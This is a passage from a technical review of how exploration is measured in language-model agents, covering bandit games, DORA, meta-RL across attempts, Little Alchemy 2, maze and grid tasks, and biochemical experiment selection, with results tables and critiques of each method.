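Chen and colleagues measured greedy choices, abandoned arms and agreement with UCB, which is more than most studies of training measure. But the prompt printed in their paper doesn't state how many rounds remain. A model trained on it can learn to favour arms it has rarely tried, but it has no way to explore more when the horizon is longer.

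### Choosing with a separate score

*DORA Explorer* describes a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model lists several possible actions, and a program scores each one from the probabilities the model gives its tokens. A high average probability raises the score, and large differences between the tokens' probabilities lower it. The program then samples an action using a softmax rule that favours high scores. In the bandit test, the inverse temperature rose from zero at the start of the game to 40 at the end.

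The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B on Krishnamurthy and colleagues' main five-button game. The model played 20 games of 500 rounds in each setting, and the simple rules played 1,000 games.

| Player | Regret | Rounds on best button | Games with best button abandoned by halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, temperature 0 | 90.0 | 10% | 90% |
| Llama, temperature 1 | 86.9 | 13% | 85% |
| Llama, temperature 1.5 | 34.6 | 68% | 0% |
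| Llama with DORA | 28.7 | 70% | 0% |
| Greedy | 48.5 | 52% | 47% |
| Thompson sampling | 25.7 | 74% | 0% |
| UCB | 17.6 | 82% | 1% |

At temperature zero, Llama did much worse than the greedy rule, which at least tries every button once. The figures are consistent with Llama pressing the best button throughout two of the 20 games and never pressing it in the other 18.

DORA ended this lock-in by adding noise, which is a form of random exploration. Its score measures the probability the model assigns to an answer and has no term for uncertainty about a button. The program controls the exploration, shifting from exploring to exploiting on a schedule that the experimenters set.

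Ordinary sampling noise had much of the same effect. In the 500-round games, raising the temperature from 0 to 1.5 reduced regret 90% as much as DORA did. DORA's advantage was clearer in 200-round games, where its regret was 15.3 points, compared with 28.5 at temperature 1.5. DORA's schedule seems to help mainly by removing the noise sooner.

DORA also does well in text adventures, where the player types commands to explore rooms and complete tasks. There, the model controls when to explore and how random the choice is. On the TextWorld games, Qwen2.5-7B with DORA scored 45.4% of the maximum, compared with 31.4% with the best prompting method.

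In these games, the program also discards any action the model has already tried in response to the same text. This simple form of directed exploration was not enough by itself. In a control experiment, the program chose uniformly from the same list of new actions, and the score fell to 15.3%, below the plain model's 29.2%. New actions helped only when the program also used their scores to remove implausible ones. The rule against repeated actions would seldom apply in the bandit, because the summary the model sees changes with every press.

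### Training across attempts

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent little reason to use one attempt at a task to gather information for the next. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, 2025) changed this by training an agent on series of up to three attempts at the same task. After a failed attempt, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong, and the prompt for the next attempt includes that reflection and the record of earlier attempts.

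The credit for an action in the first attempt is

reward in attempt 1 + 0.6 × reward in attempt 2 + 0.36 × reward in attempt 3

leaving aside a further discount within each attempt. An action that earns nothing now can still earn credit if it leads to success later. This gives information a value that depends on having attempts left, much as it does in the horizon task. A smaller weight than 0.6 would favour immediate success, and a larger one would favour early exploration.

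Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in this way on many instances of several tasks. Success rates were higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same number of attempts, by 11 percentage points in Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), 14 in Minesweeper and 19 in a simulated web shop. The trained agents also did better on harder and unfamiliar tasks.

The paper's evidence of exploration is that the trained model's attempts at Minesweeper were more varied than those of a model trained in the ordinary way. But the paper also describes this variety as retained from the original model, so the method may prevent a loss of variety as much as it teaches a new skill. Variety also doesn't distinguish directed from random exploration, since an agent that clicks at random produces varied games too. In Sokoban the whole board is visible from the start, so the gain there probably comes from correcting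 failed plans rather than uncovering hidden facts.

A tester could adapt the horizon task into a more direct test by telling the trained agent that it has either one attempt or three at the same Minesweeper board, then comparing its first attempts. An agent that has learned directed exploration should choose more informative squares when told it has three, even at a greater risk of hitting a mine. If its clicks only become more varied, it has learned random exploration.

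## Testing exploration in open-ended and agent tasks

A bandit prompt lists every option, and the list stays the same throughout the game. Agents that search files, write software or plan experiments often face thousands of options, some of which they can reach only by trying others first. One result can also give information about many similar options, which doesn't happen in a standard bandit.

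Models also stop exploring too early in these tasks. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), language models had a limited number of queries to find high rewards in several interactive tasks. Simple strategies that first explore and then exploit beat the models on every task and at every query limit. When searching for the highest point of a hidden landscape, Qwen2.5-7B often committed to a lower peak and spent most of its remaining queries nearby.

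Reward is an even poorer measure of exploration in open-ended and agent tasks than in a bandit, because a model may already know good answers from its training or find one by luck. Researchers have therefore developed measures based on what an agent finds and how it chooses.

### Combining elements in Little Alchemy 2

*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) tested models on the video game Little Alchemy 2. The player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines two elements at a time to discover new ones, such as steam from water and fire. The game has 720 elements and 259,560 possible pairs, but only 3,452 of the pairs (1.3%) produce anything. All ten pairs of the four starting elements produce something, but successful pairs become rarer as the player collects more elements, so a player who combines elements at random soon stalls.

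Each model had 500 trials, and the prompt included the rules, the model's current elements and its past attempts. The human data came from 29,493 players.

| Player | Elements discovered, on average |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| People | 42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85 |
| o1 | 177 |

According to the paper's abstract, only OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did better than people, but another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, also found significantly more elements than people did.

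The comparison favours the models. The human players made about 4.7 million attempts, an average of 159 each, and 90% of them stopped before 500. If the human average of 42 includes everyone, people reached it with less than a third of the attempts the models had. In that case, the three weaker models are further behind people than the table suggests, and part of the reasoning models' lead comes from extra attempts. Recipes for this game are also easy to find online, so a model may have learned some of them in training. A new game with sensible but unpublished recipes would reduce this second advantage.

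### Empowerment and uncertainty

A player in an alchemy game might choose an element because she has rarely used it or because it opens up further possibilities. Researchers call the second preference empowerment. In this game, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one, so "human" is more empowering. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* reports that Brändle and colleagues found that adults playing the game tried to maximize empowerment.

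Pan and colleagues define the empowerment of a pair of elements A and B as

E(A, B) = P(the pair works) × Σᵢ P(the result is i) × E(i)

where E(i) is the empowerment of element i. As a simplified example, let E(i) be the number of new elements that i leads to. A pair with a 20% chance of producing "human", and otherwise nothing, is then worth 0.2 × 83 = 16.6, while a pair that is certain to produce "alien" is worth 1. Pan and colleagues took their values from a neural network that Brändle and colleagues had built, then raised an element's value after each successful combination and lowered it slightly after each failure.

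The study measured an element's uncertainty as √(log T / (t + 1)), where T is the number of trials and t is the number of times the player has chosen the element. This closely resembles the bonus in UCB. After 100 trials, an element the player has never chosen has an uncertainty of 2.15, and one chosen 20 times has an uncertainty of 0.47.

A regression then predicts whether the player chooses an element:

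log(P / (1 − P)) = b₀ + b₁ × trial number + b₂ × uncertainty + b₃ × empowerment

A positive b₂ indicates directed exploration, and a positive b₃ indicates a preference for empowering elements. The two can conflict, since an element like "human" stays useful long after the player knows it well. Most of the models had an empowerment weight near zero, well below people's. o1 had higher weights than people on both empowerment and uncertainty.

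Raising the sampling temperature increased the regression weight on uncertainty but left the weight on empowerment unchanged. Adding noise should weaken a preference, so the higher temperature probably did not make the models seek information. It did make the larger models repeat old combinations less often, which can look like an increase in directed exploration because the regression has no term for perseveration. Most of the new combinations the models tried at higher temperatures failed.

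### Do models decide too fast?

Pan and colleagues looked inside Llama 3.1 70B to find out why it made so little use of empowerment. For each of the model's 80 layers, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that separates the layer's activity into features, and looked for the features most closely related to uncertainty, empowerment and the model's choices.

Correlation with uncertainty was strongest at layer 2 (r = 0.73), and correlation with empowerment was strongest at layer 72 (r = 0.55). The feature that best predicted the choice was at layer 1. Pan and colleagues suggest that the model may choose before it has processed empowerment, which they call thinking "too fast".

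A feature can predict a choice without determining it, though. An element's uncertainty depends on how often the model has chosen it, and the early layers may only encode how often its name appears in the prompt. If the model tends to repeat or avoid familiar elements, that count will predict its choice even if later layers determine that choice.

One of the paper's own experiments also provides evidence against the claim that the model decides early. Switching off the empowerment feature made the model's choices depend even less on empowerment, so activity at layer 72 must still affect the choice. It can do so because the model produces its answer only after the last layer.

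Their other interventions do little to support the explanation. Switching off the uncertainty feature made most of the model's answers invalid, so that feature seems to matter for playing the game at all. Strengthening the empowerment feature did not improve performance. In Llama 3.1 8B, the feature that best predicted choices was at layer 15, between the peaks for uncertainty (layer 7) and empowerment (layer 22), so the choice signal did not come first in that model.

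The models' written reasoning provides separate evidence. DeepSeek-R1 wrote much more than GPT-4o before each choice and kept returning to past attempts and possible combinations, while GPT-4o moved quickly to an answer. But the two models differ in many other ways. Pan and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to reason step by step, reflect and avoid repeating itself. With these instructions, GPT-4o averaged 43 elements, which was not a significant improvement, although the test probably had too few runs to detect a moderate one.

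The results show that the weaker models made little use of empowerment, but the explanation is still a hypothesis, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the cause is unclear. Varying the length of reasoning within one model would test the hypothesis better than comparing DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o.

### The reward an optimal exploiter could earn

An agent can explore well and earn little, or earn a lot from the first good option it finds. Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, separate the two by asking how much a perfect exploiter could earn using only what the agent has discovered. They split regret into two parts:

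exploration gap = best possible reward − reward an optimal exploiter could earn from the agent's discoveries

exploitation gap = reward the optimal exploiter could earn − reward the agent earned

In one example, the highest possible reward is 15. The agent first follows a familiar route, then tries a new one that gives less reward along the way but reveals where a larger reward is.

| Episode | Agent earns | Optimal exploiter could earn | Exploration gap | Exploitation gap | Regret |
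|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar route | 9 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| New route | 3 | 12 | 3 | 9 | 12 |

Regret doubles, although the agent has learned something valuable. The exploration gap correctly falls by half.

Grams and colleagues told eleven language models to explore mazes and grids of rooms containing balls worth 1 to 10 points. The layout stayed the same between episodes, and the agent could collect at most three balls per episode. The table gives averages for some of the players in the grids of rooms.

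| Player | Reward earned | Optimal exploiter could earn | Rooms visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 11.8 | 19.4 | 88% |
| Mistral Large | 13.9 | 19.2 | 79% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.9 | 16.1 | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.1 | 15.0 | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 11.4 | 14.2 | 54% |
| Random walk | 3.1 | 14.2 | 69% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than o1-mini but discovered much less. The random walk earned about a quarter as much as GPT-4o, yet an optimal exploiter could have earned the same amount from either one's discoveries. The random walk also visited more rooms than nine of the eleven models, which kept returning to places they had already seen, especially the first rewarding ones.

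The models had explicit instructions to gather information, so their large exploration gaps reflect poor exploration more than a preference for immediate reward. Under these instructions, a large exploitation gap is not necessarily a fault, because it includes the reward an agent gives up to explore.

The measure requires an optimal exploiter. The experimenter can program one for a small map with fixed rewards, but not for most real tasks. When Grams and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B as the exploiter instead, the results were unreliable. In a noisy bandit, the experimenter would also have to decide what counts as a discovery, because a single payout doesn't reveal an arm's average.

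### Finding and using information in agent tasks

A simpler check is whether the agent ever found what it needed. *You Know What I Mean* (2026) applies this to agents that search for an item a user has referred to in conversation. Among the stronger models, 70% to 92% of failures happened before the agent had found the right item. Once agents had found the item, they selected it 87% to 91% of the time.

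*Aegis* (2025) attributes a much smaller share of failures to poor exploration. In tasks such as managing files and retrieving medical records, failing to gather critical information accounted for 27% to 30% of failures by GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3. The share depends on the task and on how researchers classify failures, so neither result is a general rate for agents.

*Look Before You Leap* (2026) lets a model explore an environment before it knows the task, and measures the share of checkpoints the model covers. A second model, always Qwen3-4B, then attempts the tasks with and without this exploration, so differences in the benefit come from the explorer. When Qwen3-4B was the explorer, reinforcement learning on tasks lowered its average coverage from 28.5% to 18.8%. Gemma2 2B, however, tried more buttons after training on bandit rewards. Training for reward can therefore widen or narrow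 exploration, presumably depending on what the training tasks require.

### Counting errors on a partly hidden map

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, count moves that no sensible strategy would make. (This is a different group from the Park and colleagues whose weighted histories helped GPT-4 in the bandit game.) Their agent moves one cell at a time on a grid to find and activate a goal, but some locations only work after the agent has activated others. Locations have random names such as "D7UX", so the agent cannot guess the order from the names.

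The right kind of move depends on what the agent has found so far:

- If no known location is ready to activate, the agent must explore, and its targets are reachable cells it has not visited.
- If the goal is ready, the agent must go there.
- If another location is ready and no unvisited cells remain, the agent must go to a ready location.
- If another location is ready and unvisited cells remain, the agent may do either.

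A move is an error if it neither reaches a target nor brings the agent closer to one. What the agent should have been doing determines the type of error. Errors in the last situation count as both exploration and exploitation errors.

This rule alone would miss an agent that walks back and forth between targets. An agent in the middle of a corridor with unvisited cells beyond both ends could step up, return, step down and return again. Every step brings it closer to one end, yet it makes no progress. Park and colleagues therefore also track how often the agent closes a loop, visits a cell more than twice or uses the same connection more than twice since it last made progress. In this example, the second return is an error because it is the third visit to the middle cell.

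Across 13 models, differences in exploration error (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for about 95% of the variation in success, and differences in exploitation error for less than 1%. This is partly due to the task's design, because an agent that never finds the necessary locations cannot finish, however well it uses the ones it has found. Failed runs also last longer, which gives the agent more time to go in circles.

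Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded every time but moved differently. In the second half of a run, Gemini entered more unvisited cells, while Opus could choose a familiar route even when an unfamiliar one was just as short. Neither choice is an error, but new cells have no further use once the goal is within reach, so Gemini may be behaving like the invented horizon-task player who likes novelty even at the last choice.

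Summarizing the agent's history helped here too. A program listed the cells the agent had visited, the reachable cells it had not visited, and the locations ready to activate, all of which the history already contained. With this list, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63% to 93%, while its exploration error fell from 0.30 to 0.05 and its exploitation error from 0.16 to 0.04. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite improved in the same way. This summary directly lists what the agent has not tried, unlike a bandit summary.

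Meaningful names had mixed effects. When the locations were named after ingredients and steps for a pasta dish, GPT-4.1 succeeded in 45% of runs, compared with 15% with random names. With 20 runs each, a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite succeeded in 25% of runs with either kind of name, but made more exploration errors and fewer exploitation errors with the meaningful ones.

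Park and colleagues have released code that lets a tester set the prompt, the difficulty of the task and how much exploration a map requires. They advise against ranking models by error rates alone, because each agent's route determines which situations it faces.

### When a model says it is exploring

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared what models wrote about exploring with the experiments they chose. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, proposed experiments in ten rounds and received real results from seven existing datasets. In one dataset, each experiment combines a base, a ligand, a solvent, a concentration and a temperature, and the model could test 50 of the 1,728 combinations.

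The reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces. Another language model read each trace and rated the intention to explore from 0 to 1. Akke and colleagues then compared these ratings with three measures of the choices themselves:

- Novelty is the share of components in which a proposal differs from the most similar experiment already tested. A proposal that changes only the solvent scores 1/5, or 0.2.
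- Rarity is higher when a proposal uses components that have seldom appeared in past experiments.
- Coverage gain is the share of all component values that the model tries for the first time. The example has 26 values, so a batch that introduces two new ones scores 2/26, or about 8%.

All three measures tend to change as the history grows, so Akke and colleagues compared each choice with a random pick from the untested candidates and corrected for the round.

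For reasoning models without tools, the stated intention did not correlate with novelty or rarity and correlated only weakly with coverage gain. Akke and colleagues report that the models usually acted on their stated intentions but chose experiments close to ones already in the prompt. The models seem to have had trouble identifying which candidates were unfamiliar. This differs from the gap between knowing and doing in Gemma2, which identified the right untried button and then pressed another.

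Akke and colleagues also fitted a choice model with one weight for predicted value and one for uncertainty. They first applied it to six known rules, including UCB and greedy choice, and it ranked them sensibly. The reasoning models avoided uncertain candidates more than any rule that used predictions, including the greedy one.

When the models received a tool that predicts each experiment's result and estimates the uncertainty, all three correlations became positive. The weight on uncertainty moved about halfway towards the weight in rules that favour uncertainty. When Akke and colleagues also removed past results from the prompt, the weight reached the range of Thompson sampling, and the correlations grew stronger.

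However, a model can explore by selecting UCB in the tool, which then supplies uncertain candidates without the model having to identify them. The positive correlations therefore show that models can choose a suitable setting, but they don't show that models have learned to recognize unfamiliar experiments themselves. More exploration also didn't reliably improve results, since removing the history had mixed effects on performance.

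Anyone scoring exploration from what these models wrote would have classified nearly all of them as explorers. Even carefully rating their stated intentions would not have shown which batches were new. Testers should measure novelty from a model's choices, compare it with random selection given the same history, and report stated intentions separately.

An instruction to explore did not change any measure of exploration in this study, but a similar instruction reduced GPT-4.1's exploration errors on Park and colleagues' maps. This is probably because an agent can easily identify an unvisited neighbouring cell, but to find an unfamiliar experiment among thousands, it must compare candidates with everything tested so far.

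When results are noisy, an agent can gain information by repeating a measurement as well as by trying something new. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models a fixed number of noisy measurements of possible proteins. Three of the models spent most of their measurements retesting promising candidates, while another relied too heavily on single readings on an artificial dataset. On that dataset, all five made worse final picks than a basic scripted strategy. Giving the models a list of untried candidates reduced retesting, and on real protein data two of the models then made much better picks. In noisy tasks, a tester should therefore count new and repeated measurements separately.

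### Models as proposers of options

Knowledge from training can help when there are too many options to try. Harris and Slivkins asked language models to suggest a short list of options, then ran the UCB algorithm on a bandit game with that list for 1,000 rounds. The score therefore depends on the whole list, not only on its best option.

In one task, the options were 1,682 films and the rewards came from one user's ratings. With ten suggestions, Mistral-7B's list earned 735 points and Qwen2.5's earned 672, compared with 570 for ten random films. With 19 suggestions, Mistral-7B's list earned 675 and Qwen2.5's earned 678, compared with 617 for one random film from each of 19 genres. Telling the models to ignore popularity made little difference.

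In another task, GPT-4o suggested titles for research papers after reading their abstracts, and the reward was the similarity between a suggested title and the real one. Across six physics categories, five suggestions from GPT-4o earned an average of 0.74 per round, compared with 0.43 for a program that chose relevant and varied titles from other papers. But a single suggestion from GPT-4o earned 0.70, so most of the advantage came from a good first guess and little from variety.

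Harris and Slivkins call this use of a model an exploration oracle. The approach is useful, but the model makes its suggestions before it sees any rewards, so the task does not test whether it looks for information missing from its results. An agent could combine the strengths of a language model and a bandit algorithm by letting the model propose options and the algorithm choose among them.

In a test of exploitation alone, models received a raw list of results for five arms and had to identify the arm with the highest average. GPT-5-mini was right every time, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse as the list grew longer. Newer models may therefore depend less on a summary to do the arithmetic for them, at least in small games.

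### Which tests separate directed from random exploration

Only two of these methods measure a preference for unfamiliar options, and none isolates random exploration.

| Method | What it measures | Separates directed from random exploration? |
|---|---|---|
| Little Alchemy regression | Weights on uncertainty and empowerment | Partly: it estimates uncertainty-seeking, but habit can distort the estimate |
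| Optimal-exploitation measure | Value of what the agent discovered | No: a random walk can score well |
| Errors on a hidden map | Moves that make no progress | No: it penalizes aimless wandering but does not measure a preference for the unknown |
| Choice model for experiments | Weights on predicted value and uncertainty | Partly: it estimates uncertainty-seeking but not random exploration |
| Proposed options | Quality of a list of suggestions | No: the model has no results to respond to |

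Akke and colleagues left total uncertainty out of their choice model because it hardly changed during such short searches. They note that the model may therefore be unsuitable for distinguishing Thompson sampling from UCB.

A tester can add the missing comparison by varying the number of trials left, as the horizon task does. In Little Alchemy 2, for example, she could save the prompt after 100 trials and send it many times, sometimes stating that one trial remains and sometimes that 400 do. With 400 trials left, a shift towards less-used elements would indicate directed exploration, and answers that only become more varied would indicate random exploration. The model's preference for empowering elements should also weaken when only one trial remains, because it will have no chance to use whatever those elements unlock.
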